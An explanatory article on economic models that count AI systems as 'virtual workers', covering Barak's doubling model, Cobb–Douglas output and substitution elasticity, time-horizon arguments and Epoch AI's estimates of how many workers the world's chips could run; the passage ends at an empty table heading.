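# AI as virtual workers: stylised models and how fast AI could become a main source of labour

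## What it means to count AI as labour

Economists who study growth divide the inputs to production into labour, the work people do, and capital, the buildings, machines and software they use. Some models of advanced AI count running AI systems as extra workers instead of capital. A *virtual worker* in such a model is the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time person on tasks the AI can perform. Companies can add computing capacity much faster than a country can add people, and the AI itself keeps improving, so the virtual workforce could grow in number and quality at once. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), reasoned from this that AI would become the dominant source of labour in the United States within a decade of supplying its first 100,000 or so workers. Economists have built more elaborate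 versions with a few tools, most of them much older than AI.

### Capital that does the work of labour

A machine counts as capital because of where it comes from and who earns the return on it. A workshop buys a lathe with money it could have spent on something else, the lathe wears out, and its owner keeps what it earns. People differ in both respects, because nobody can order another million of them for next year and they keep their own pay. A lathe also needs a machinist. One machinist with ten lathes makes little more than one with two, so an economy that adds ordinary machines without adding people to use them gains less and less from each new one.

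AI has features of both capital and labour. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, classes it as capital because investment creates it, and also as "synthetic labor" because it now does translation, document review and other cognitive work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise treats artificial labour as similar to labour in production and to capital in how it is accumulated and owned.

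The argument depends on AI doing whole tasks unaided. A chatbot that helps a lawyer draft faster is a better tool, which an economist can count as capital like the lawyer's laptop, whereas a system that takes in the papers and returns a finished contract has done the work of a second lawyer. One model can include both kinds of AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for instance, treats AI as a second type of capital that may complement human cognitive work or replace it. Whether AI is called labour or capital therefore matters less than whether it adds to the labour term of the formula and whether the economy can use its output to buy more AI.

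Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, answer yes to both. In their simplest model, labour includes both human and digital workers. Each year the economy saves part of its output and divides the savings between ordinary capital and AI. The number of digital workers grows by the amount invested in AI divided by the cost of building a system that does one person's work, minus the digital workers that wear out. They put that cost at roughly $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, $15 billion would add a million workers. The figure assumes that software is as efficient as the brain, which is a big assumption.

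In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) propose treating digital labour as a third factor of production, beside capital and human labour, partly because duplicating a model costs almost nothing. That is true of copying the model file, but each running copy needs chips and electricity, and a chip being used for one customer's work is unavailable for another's. Virtual workers are therefore scarce, and counting them is useful only because they are scarce.

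### From chips to workers

*Inference compute* is the computing capacity used to run trained models rather than train new ones. Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Each token takes a certain amount of arithmetic, so a given stock of chips can process only so many tokens a day. Converting those tokens into a number of workers requires an exchange rate, which is hard to set.

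*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts tokens into days of human work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

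A data centre that processes a billion tokens a day holds about 4,200 virtual workers if the conversion is based on human thinking speed, but between 125 and 1,250 if it is based on the tokens AI uses for software tasks. The estimates differ because the conversion rate depends on the work. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for a translation than human thinking speed would suggest, and far more for debugging. Epoch AI also stress that any such count applies only to tasks that AI can already do. A million virtual workers might therefore not include one who could hold down an ordinary office job.

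### The production function

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The one that economists reach for first is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from given inputs. The exponent *a* is between 0 and 1. Raising capital by 1% raises output by about *a* per cent, and raising labour by 1% raises it by about 1−*a* per cent. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, while doubling only one of them increases output by a smaller amount.

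Windows on Theory gives an example with a = 0.4 and a US labour force of 160 million. Adding ten million virtual workers, with capital and productivity unchanged, multiplies output by (170/160)^0.6, a gain of about 4%. Adding enough virtual workers to double the workforce multiplies output by 2^0.6, a gain of about 52%. Output less than doubles because twice as many workers share the same machines and buildings.

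The same formula gives the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If employers pay each input what its last unit adds to output, labour as a whole receives 1−a, here 60%, however many workers there are. But labour now includes virtual workers, who make up half of the doubled workforce. Their owners receive half of the 60%, which leaves 30% of national income for human workers, whose pay per person falls by about 24%. If investment later doubles the capital stock too, pay returns to its earlier level, but the human share stays at 30%.

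### How easily one replaces the other

That calculation added virtual workers to human ones as if they were interchangeable, or what economists call *perfect substitutes*. Most inputs are *imperfect substitutes*. A restaurant can make do with fewer waiters if it has more cooks, but only up to a point. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, employers raise the ratio of AI work to human work by σ per cent. σ is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

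A small calculation shows how much depends on σ. Suppose people always supply 100 units of work, AI supplies 100 units at first and then more, and the standard formula for combining inputs weights the two equally.

| σ | Combined work when AI supplies 100 | When AI supplies 300 | When AI supplies 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100 | 200 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 100 | 173 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 198 |
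| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A hundredfold increase in AI multiplies the total by about fifty if σ is infinite, but does not quite double it if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the total can never pass 200, however much AI is added. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarcer input, here people, limits the total.

The effect of AI on wages also depends on σ, but with a different threshold. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) combines human and AI work in this way inside a Cobb–Douglas function. More AI raises the human wage if σ is below 1/a, where a is the capital exponent, and lowers it if σ is above that. With a = 0.4 the threshold is 2.5, so AI could replace people fairly easily and still raise their pay.

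A single σ for a whole economy averages over very different jobs. A 2003 formula by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane allowed for these differences by letting capital replace routine workers perfectly and non-routine workers only imperfectly. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) extends the formula to AI with three groups of workers. The first group, coders and data analysts, competes directly with AI on some tasks. The second uses AI tools and can move into the AI industry. The third, which includes nurses and managers, also uses the tools but does not move into the AI industry.

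Nobody can yet say with much confidence what the true value of σ is for AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) makes σ the pivotal parameter of its model but acknowledges that the available estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. Most modellers are in the same position, so they have to choose a value, and their choice strongly affects their results.

### More than half of what?

"Main source of labour" has at least three meanings, and AI could be the main source in one sense but not in another.

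*Worker equivalents* are the measure closest to the models. This approach involves counting the virtual workers and checking whether they outnumber the human ones. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) provides the formal basis. For each kind of work, the computing power spent on it is divided by the computing power needed to match one person, and the result is added to the human labour spent on it to give the amount of work done. For example, twenty people and enough chips to match thirty more count as fifty workers.

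The *share of today's tasks* is the proportion of the tasks people do now that AI has taken over, weighted by the time each task takes. It excludes new tasks and any increase in the amount of existing work.

The *share of hours worked* is the fraction of today's human working hours that people no longer work because AI does the job. It is based on human hours rather than machine running time because one AI system can run at many times human speed and in thousands of copies. Converting machine time into human time would give worker equivalents again.

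In a made-up economy, 100 people each work 40 hours a week. There are 100 tasks, and each takes up one person's week.

| What happens | AI's share of worker equivalents | AI's share of today's tasks | Fall in human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 30 tasks and does ten times as much of each; the 30 people move to the other tasks | 75% | 30% | 0% |
| AI takes over 60 tasks and does as much of each as before; the 60 people move to other or new work | 37.5% | 60% | 0% |
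| AI takes over 60 tasks and does as much of each as before; people do only the 40 that remain | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If AI becomes very cheap, people will probably want much more of what it makes, and AI can then account for more than half of all worker equivalents while humans still do 70% of the tasks on the old list. If displaced people find new work, AI can do more than half of the tasks on that list while everybody still works full time. The measures agree only when the total amount of work stays fixed, which has rarely happened since mechanisation began.

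Total hours also don't show how work is divided among people. In the last row of the table, 60 of the 100 people might have no job, or all 100 might work a two-day week. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) reports an economist's similar comparison, in which 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone give the same total hours.

### The share of income

None of the three measures is a share of income, though people often treat them as if they were. In the United States, the labour share of nonfarm business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was about 65% in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). Much of that fall came long before AI could do anyone's job, so the labour share is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

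Cheap labour can do most of the work and earn very little. Computers already carry out an enormous number of tasks but remain a small part of the economy because, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* explains, the price of computation is close to zero. In the first row of the made-up economy, AI supplies 300 worker equivalents alongside 100 people. If a virtual worker rents for one-fiftieth of a human wage, all 300 together earn as much as six people, so AI does 75% of the work for under 6% of the total pay.

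Such a gap can last only while people and AI do different things. Where both do the same task, no employer will pay a person much more than the AI would cost, and income then follows worker equivalents, as it did when people's share fell from 60% to 30%. Restrepo models the limiting case, in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Each person then earns the value of the computing power their work saves. Wages stay above zero, and on average above their level before such AI existed, but the labour share tends to zero because other income outgrows wages. Restrepo discloses serving on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company.

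### Number, quality and replacement

A model of this kind needs two quantities, the number of virtual workers (N) and the quality of each one (Q). There is a trade-off between them, because the same chips can run many copies of a weaker model or fewer copies of a stronger one. N can in principle be counted, given a rate for converting tokens into workers. Q is harder to measure because it has to cover both how well AI does a task and how many tasks it can do. Barak defines Q as one divided by the share of tasks that AI has not yet automated, so Q is 2 when AI can do half of the tasks and 4 when it can do three-quarters.

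Modellers who agreed on both numbers could still disagree about the result, because they differ over how far AI work replaces human work. If it replaces human work fully, output can grow as fast as the supply of chips. If some necessary tasks stay with people, human labour limits how fast output can grow. Restrepo argues that this limit is temporary because every task that growth depends on eventually passes to AI. From then on, computing power and human skill add to output separately instead of multiplying each other. But he assumes that AI will be able to do all work, and he doesn't say when the economy will reach this point, so a low σ (AI work substituting poorly for human work) could be the better description for five years or for fifty.

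## A model of yearly arrivals: number and quality both double

In Barak's model, published in November 2025, AI adds N(t) new workers of quality Q(t) to the economy in year t, much as a country gains workers through births and immigration. N and Q each double every year, so their product quadruples. Barak concludes from this growth that AI would dominate US labour within a decade of adding its first 100,000 or so workers. For comparison, the US population grows by about 2 million a year.

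The conclusion is fairly safe as arithmetic, since it holds even if quality never improves, provided that the number of arrivals keeps doubling. Two things are less certain: whether number should be multiplied by quality at all, and when the decade begins.

### Where the rates come from

The fourfold figure comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. When Barak wrote, METR put the doubling time at about seven months, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. He rounded this to six months, which makes the horizon four times as long each year. He then assumed that the product of N and Q grows at the same rate and split the growth evenly between them, so each doubles every year.

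The even split is only a starting point in the Windows on Theory post. Barak suggests that at one extreme, quality stays fixed and N grows tenfold a year, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about that fast. He gives no argument for tying the product to the time horizon. The link is odd because a time horizon describes which tasks one AI system can complete, not how many systems are running.

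Barak is more confident about the growth rate than about the level. AI systems do better on tidy test tasks than on real work, and he calls the loss a "messiness tax". If the length of real tasks AI can handle is a constant fraction of the length of test tasks it can complete, the tax only causes a delay. With a fraction of one-sixteenth, for example, the real-world horizon lags by four doublings, or two years at Barak's pace, but grows just as fast. If the fraction shrinks as tasks get longer, growth slows as well. Barak doubts that the fraction shrinks, but he calls the question open.

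### Counting to 160 million

In the table below, year 0 is the year the first 100,000 virtual workers arrive, and quality in that year is set at 1. The table assumes that no virtual worker ever retires and that every existing copy switches to the better model when one comes out.

| Year | New virtual workers (millions) | Total (millions) | Quality | Total × quality (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
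| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 16 | 50 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 32 | 202 |
| 9 | 51.2 | 102.3 | 512 | 52,378 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 204.7 | 1,024 | 209,613 |

Virtual workers outnumber the 160 million human workers from year 10. When their number is multiplied by their quality, they overtake human workers in year 5, or in year 6 if the early arrivals keep their original quality instead of switching to newer models.

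The last column soon becomes implausibly large, reaching 210 billion workers by year 10, or about 1,300 for every American worker. Barak writes that his calculations probably stop making sense once virtual workers outnumber people by orders of magnitude.

The claim about a decade would hold with much less growth than he assumes. The next table shows how fast the total would have to grow each year to reach 160 million in exactly ten years.

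| Virtual workers at the start | Growth needed per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| 1 million | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| 10 million | 1.3 times | 30 months |

Fourfold growth means two doublings a year, but a start from 100,000 virtual workers requires just over one. Barak could therefore still be right about the decade if doublings came only a little over half as often as he assumes. A start from 10 million requires only 32% growth a year, which is fast for a labour force but ordinary for a young industry.

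### If growth slows halfway

Barak himself gives reasons to doubt that the doubling can continue for ten years. The time horizon grew while computing power, staff and investment at AI companies were all growing exponentially, and he notes that each further doubling of those inputs is harder to achieve than the last. However, he saw no sign of a slowdown in late 2025.

Suppose that the number of arrivals doubles every year up to year 5, as in the first table, and grows more slowly after that. This calculation does not include quality.

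| Growth in yearly arrivals after year 5 | Year in which the total passes 160 million |
|---|---|
| 100% (no slowdown) | 10 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 0% (3.2 million arrive every year) | 54 |

A moderate slowdown delays the crossing by two years, but a severe one delays it beyond any useful forecast. The last row overstates the total because chips wear out. If each chip lasted five years, 3.2 million arrivals a year would hold the total at 16 million, and virtual workers would never outnumber people. With continued doubling, wear hardly matters because the last five years of arrivals make up 198 million of the 205 million in year 10.

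An observer in year 5 could also predict little from AI's share of the workforce. Virtual workers would make up under 4% of all workers whether the total was about to reach 205 million or stop at 16 million. The growth rate of arrivals would be far more informative.

### What the extra workers would produce

Barak's output figures come from the earlier Cobb–Douglas example, which holds capital and productivity fixed. By the same formula, fifty million extra workers raise output by (210/160)^0.6 − 1, or about 18%.

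On the path where only the number doubles, nearly all of the gain comes late. Virtual workers have raised output by about 2% in year 5, 35% in year 9 and 64% in year 10, so output would grow by about 22% in the final year alone. If the workers are multiplied by their quality, the same 6.3 million virtual workers in year 5 would raise output by 63% instead of 2%. Barak's own output figures use headcounts, without adjusting for quality.

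Holding capital fixed understates the long-run gains. When the workforce doubles and the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, each unit of capital earns about 52% more, so investors have good reason to build more. If capital eventually grows at the same rate as the workforce, output does too.

| Extra virtual workers | Output gain, capital fixed | Output gain, capital grows in step |
|---|---|---|
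| 10 million | 4% | 6% |
| 50 million | 18% | 31% |
| 160 million | 52% | 100% |

The fixed-capital calculation also treats the virtual workers as free. They run on chips, which are capital, so an economy that gains 160 million virtual workers has either invested heavily or given up other investment to pay for them. In Restrepo's limiting case of full automation, growth comes from the expansion of computing power. Holding productivity fixed also leaves out any new technology that the virtual workers invent.

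Two readers of the post questioned its treatment of output. One asked what would happen to measured GDP if total output rose tenfold while the price of AI fell a thousandfold. Barak's formula concerns real output, the quantity of goods and services, which is hard to measure when prices and quality change so quickly. The other reader objected to a separate estimate in the post, that automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by about 42%. The displaced workers would have to find other tasks, and the reader asked why their work there would not bring diminishing returns, as extra labour does in the Cobb–Douglas calculation. The 42% estimate is right only if an hour spent on the remaining tasks produces as much as before, however many people move into them.

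### From longer tasks to fewer tasks left over

Barak uses the length of tasks to argue that quality will grow exponentially. Suppose that AI can do every task up to its time horizon, h, and none beyond it. Suppose also that the share of tasks that take a person longer than T is proportional to 1/T, so that half as many tasks take over two hours as take over one. The unautomated share, u, is then the share of tasks longer than h, so it is proportional to 1/h and halves each time the horizon doubles.

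For AI to go from automating half of all tasks to 31/32 of them, u, the share not yet automated, has to fall from 1/2 to 1/32. That takes four halvings, or two years if the horizon doubles every six months. The horizon is *inversely* proportional to u. The post describes it as proportional, but this slip doesn't affect the calculation, because u still halves each time the horizon doubles.

Barak also puts the argument in terms of chess ratings. He treats the logarithm of a task's length as its rating, and a model with the same rating has an even chance of completing the task. The 1/T assumption means that the number of tasks falls exponentially as the rating rises. Chess players' ratings follow something closer to a bell curve, which falls off faster. If task ratings did the same, each doubling of the horizon would automate a growing share of the remaining tasks, and automation would speed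 up towards the end.

He calls the 1/T assumption "very rough and not really justified". One problem is that it counts tasks, while a claim about labour concerns working time. Long tasks are rare but each takes many hours, and under the 1/T rule these two effects cancel exactly, so tasks of one to two hours take up as much total working time as tasks of two to four hours, or of four to eight. A job whose tasks range from one hour to 1,024 hours (about six months of full-time work) spans ten doublings, each with a tenth of the working time. When the horizon reaches 32 hours, AI can do 97% of the job's tasks, but those tasks take up only half of the working time.

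Shares of tasks and shares of time differ in real jobs too. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined US survey data on how often workers do each task with a language model's rankings of which tasks take longer. An earlier study had classed 44% of massage therapists' tasks as ones that language models could help with, such as keeping treatment records and drawing up treatment plans. By the new estimate, those tasks take up 16% of the working day. Weighting tasks by time lowered the share that language models could help with for most occupations, but raised it for the most exposed ones.

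Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fixes this part of the argument by weighting tasks by the hours they take. In his version, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as 1/T^k. Barak's halving corresponds to k = 1 on this measure. Tadepalli's central estimate from data is 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87.

| k | Share of remaining work removed by each doubling | Time from half to 31/32, at six months per doubling |
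|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| 1.31 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 1.87 | 73% | 1.1 years |

Barak's guess falls well inside the range, but the range is based on little data. The central estimate depends on 15 tasks longer than four hours in METR's test suite, and lowering the cut-off to one hour reduces k to 0.52. METR also chose the tasks, so their spread of lengths may not match that of paid work. Tadepalli studies the automation of AI research, and software tasks are a better proxy for that than for the whole economy.

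Both versions need a sharp cutoff, with AI succeeding at nearly every task shorter than the horizon. Barak infers one from METR's software tasks, on which success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Other kinds of work seem to lack one. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 mostly text-based work tasks. They counted a result as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Models succeeded 60% of the time on average, and their success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long.

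On such a flat curve, the horizon can grow fast while the remainder shrinks slowly. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than Barak assumed, but the failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If u shrank at that pace, going from half to 31/32 would take nine to eleven years instead of two. The failure rate is an imperfect stand-in for u, since an employer might hand over a task only when AI almost never fails at it, and the data only cover models through the third quarter of 2025. Still, this is the closest available test of Barak's step from horizons to tasks, and it suggests that u shrinks at a quarter of the pace he assumed, or less.

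The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are better defined and less messy than real ones, and that many need little background knowledge. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay from the Gradient Updates newsletter, points out that people still write billions of emails, even though most take less than an hour to write. Its main explanation is that METR's estimates come from a narrow set of tasks and may not carry over to others. If so, each field of work has its own horizon, and no single task length separates what AI can do from what it can't.

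### Three speeds in one post

Barak uses different speeds for quality in different parts of his post. In the task-length argument, u falls by a factor of four each year, which would make Q grow fourfold. In the model of arrivals, Q only doubles, because the fourfold growth is split between a doubling of N and a doubling of Q. He later calls the fourfold fall in u "very aggressive and arguably unrealistic" and suggests that a factor of 1.1 might be more reasonable, which means automating about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Going from half of all tasks automated to 31/32 takes two years if u falls by a factor of four each year, four years if it halves, and 29 years if it falls by a factor of 1.1.

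The slowest case fits the historical record best. Barak notes that over the past 80 years automation has advanced roughly linearly, at a single-digit percentage a year that often declined. An exponential fall in u would break with that pattern. His charts come from an earlier version of the work by Jones and Tonetti (2026), two economists who measure how much of past US growth came from automation. According to a Princeton University summary, AI may also deliver explosive growth in their account, but with a delay of about 75 years, because people still have to do tasks in which productivity rises slowly.

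The claim about a decade holds even with the slowest growth in quality. If N doubles every year and Q grows by only 10% a year, the product passes 160 million in year 9, one year earlier than with no improvement in quality. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the number of workers. Quality determines whether there would be enough for all those workers to do.

### Can quality stand in for number?

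Multiplying N by Q treats one worker of quality 32 as equal to 32 workers of quality 1. Economists often make this kind of adjustment. For example, they count a graduate as two workers if the graduate produces twice as much per hour as a school-leaver. Barak mentions years of schooling as one reading of Q, and the multiplication is reasonable on that reading.

His own definition, Q = 1/u, instead measures the range of tasks a virtual worker can do. A worker who can do more kinds of task does not get more work done in a day. A plumber who learns wiring can take on jobs that used to need an electrician, but she still does one person's work. On this definition, the 6.3 million virtual workers of year 5 do the work of 6.3 million people, whatever their quality, and the 202 million in the last column of the first table has no clear meaning.

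The definition also causes a problem in year 0. Q = 1 means that u = 1, so AI can't do any tasks and the first 100,000 workers would have nothing to do. The quality column therefore makes sense only as growth relative to year 0. If AI could do half of all tasks in year 0, Q would start at 2 and reach 64 in year 5, leaving under 2% of tasks to people. If AI could do only a tenth of tasks in year 0, the first doubling of Q would raise that share to 55%.

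Tadepalli objects to letting number substitute for quality. He points out that in the standard models of research, enough first-year computer-science students can replace any leading researcher, and by the same logic enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. He finds this implausible and separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a given stock of chips does on those tasks. Raising only the share spreads the same chips over more tasks, while raising only the amount of work leaves people as the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. In his model, total research capacity can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. Applied to the US workforce in year 5, the same limit gives 166 million workers, compared with the 362 million that Barak's product implies.

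The range of tasks also limits how many virtual workers an economy can use. In the rigid case where output needs every task in fixed proportions, suppose all 160 million people move to the tasks that AI can't do. They would then supply a share u of all the work, so the total would be 160 million divided by u, or 160 million × Q. Virtual workers would do the rest, so the economy could use at most 160 million × (Q − 1) of them.

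If AI can do a fifth of tasks, Q is 1.25 and the limit is 40 million virtual workers. The limit reaches 160 million only when AI can do half of all tasks, and AI would have to be able to do 56% of tasks for all 205 million virtual workers of year 10 to be employed. Real economies are more flexible, since customers buy more of whatever gets cheap, but surplus virtual accountants still can't move into work that AI can't do, such as repairing roofs.

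Barak's use of the time horizon raises a related problem. *Are we there yet*, a podcast discussion of METR's work, asks whether completing one ten-hour task is equivalent to reliably completing ten one-hour subtasks. Both amount to ten hours of human work, but the large task also requires someone to divide it into pieces, notice when a piece is wrong and fit the results together. Ten systems that can each complete only one-hour tasks may not be able to do that, in which case adding more of them would not make up for the shorter horizon. A longer horizon also would not increase the hours of work that a fixed stock of chips can supply.

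### When the ten years begin

The decade in Barak's model starts when AI supplies a noticeable number of workers. He declines to forecast when that will happen and focuses on how quickly a noticeable effect would become a very large one.

Counting the first 100,000 virtual workers is also hard. Epoch AI's highest estimate of how many workers a given number of tokens represents is 34 times its lowest, a gap of about five doublings. If the number of workers doubles every year, two analysts who agree on how many chips the country has could still disagree by about five years on when the decade began. Such counts also measure what the chips could do, whereas Barak's claim holds only if employers have given the work to AI. He concedes that his reasoning about tasks ignores adoption, and that firms may leave people doing many tasks that AI could do. He adds that adoption might come in sudden jumps,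 as firms start using abilities that AI has had for some time.

A reader of the Windows on Theory post asked Barak why the economy had hardly changed if AI systems kept improving on tests. The reader suspected that developers tune their models to the tests and that the models still make simple mistakes in real use. The reader added that AI was not replacing interns even in software engineering, and asked whether Barak would fundamentally revise his outlook if that were still true in 2027.

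If interns still had jobs in 2027, that would be evidence against the growth rates Barak takes from test results. It would not refute the model, since he could reply that the decade had not begun. A firmer test becomes possible once someone can count 100,000 virtual workers in American firms. For the model to hold, the total must then multiply by about 2.1 a year on average, and two or three annual counts would show whether it was on course.

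## How many virtual workers the world's chips can run

Barak's decade begins when AI supplies about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million virtual workers on tasks its models could do. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a factor of 750. If the number of virtual workers doubles every year, growing by that factor would take nine and a half years, nearly the whole decade.

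### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Analysts usually count AI hardware in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would have the same computing power. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference (running models for users). The rest went to training and experiments.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that suits inference, so 480,000 of them could perform about 8 × 10^25 a day. In practice they perform far fewer, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI gets 5% to 30% of the peak and estimated about 10^25 operations a day.

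A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which means 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, 10^25 operations a day would produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens.

Usage figures provide a check on the hardware estimate. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and, at the rate it was growing, would have reached 4 billion by September. If the average message takes 4,000 tokens, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added 25% for companies that connect their own software to the models, which brought the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the hardware and usage estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

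The number of workers depends on how many tokens make up a day's work.

| Tokens for one day of human work | Where the figure comes from | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 79 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

The median of 7 million is close to the geometric mean of the two ends of the software range, √(2.4 × 24), or about 7.5 million. Giving thinking speed equal weight would have produced about 24 million, so the published figure gives much more weight to the software tasks. That choice is more cautious and probably better, because the software tasks measure what a model uses to finish a job.

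Seven million virtual workers would be over three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.2% of the world's workforce. They would be cheap. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 with a software engineer and $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

### A brain's worth of computing

Some earlier estimates divided computing power by the power of a human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are enough for about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounded to 100,000. Epoch AI said this was around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as many.

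Part of that gap comes from a difference in working hours. The brain calculation is based on workers who think around the clock, while the token calculation is based on eight-hour days. One worker running around the clock equals three eight-hour workers, so the brain method gives about 350,000 eight-hour workers, which cuts the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest comes from how little arithmetic language models need. To produce tokens at the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, 200 to 1,200 times fewer than the estimate for the brain. But it uses several times as many tokens as it would take to write out a person's thoughts, which offsets part of that advantage.

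The two methods may measure different things. Token counts cover tasks that current models can do, whereas a brain's worth of computing is a guess at what a system would need to do everything a person can. Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 per digital worker, which uses the brain figure, looks far too high for the narrow AI workers of 2025 but could be about right for a system that could do everything a person can.

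### Counting by memory

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If everyone else had split their chips between training and inference as OpenAI did, and run equally efficient models, the world could have supported at least 23 million virtual workers that year.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2 October 2026) summarises a newer Epoch AI study that covers the whole world and counts agents instead of tokens. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The study starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of Nvidia GB300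 chips, a 2025 design, and multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once.

Memory also limits the number of agents per chip. A model working through a long task stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written so far, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, gives its size in bytes as

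2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × sequence length × batch × bytes per number

The layers are the model's successive stages of processing. The heads and their dimension set how many numbers each layer stores per token. The 2 is there because each token has both a "key" and a "value". Sequence length is the number of tokens in a session, and batch is the number of sessions.

An invented model with 60 layers, 8 heads and a dimension of 128, storing each number in one byte, would need 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 bytes of cache per token, or about 32 gigabytes for a session of 262,000 tokens. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so it could hold at most about nine such sessions, and perhaps eight once the model's parameters take up some of the space. According to TrendForce, when the memory is full, the system has to either discard part of the cache and compute it again or move it to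 slower storage.

Epoch AI used this method to estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, which is 11 to 58 times as many. An employer's choice of model can therefore affect the number of agents more than several years of chip production.

### From running agents to full-time workers

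An agent can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye count one agent as 4.2 employees, which gives the equivalent of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If a person works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and illness, and an agent runs for all 8,760, the ratio is 4.9 and the range becomes 160 to 830 million. The 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek's model would match about 8 billion full-time workers by Li and Bye's ratio.

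Assuming that agents run nonstop is generous. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that agents now spend most of their time waiting for a person's next instruction, and an agent that serves an office has little to do at night. If agents work only while people do, the ratio of agent hours to human hours falls to one, which leaves 33 to 171 million virtual workers.

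An hour of running time also differs from an hour of human work. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour. That equals six hours of human work if measured by thinking speed, but between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours if measured by the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks. Li and Bye count only hours of running time and note that agents can work much faster than people, though with varying quality.

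Much of the hardware will be used for things other than running virtual workers, such as training. Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20% of computing power serves paying customers. Barak's model describes the United States, but some of the chips are in other countries. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

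| Adjustment | Full-time workers at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
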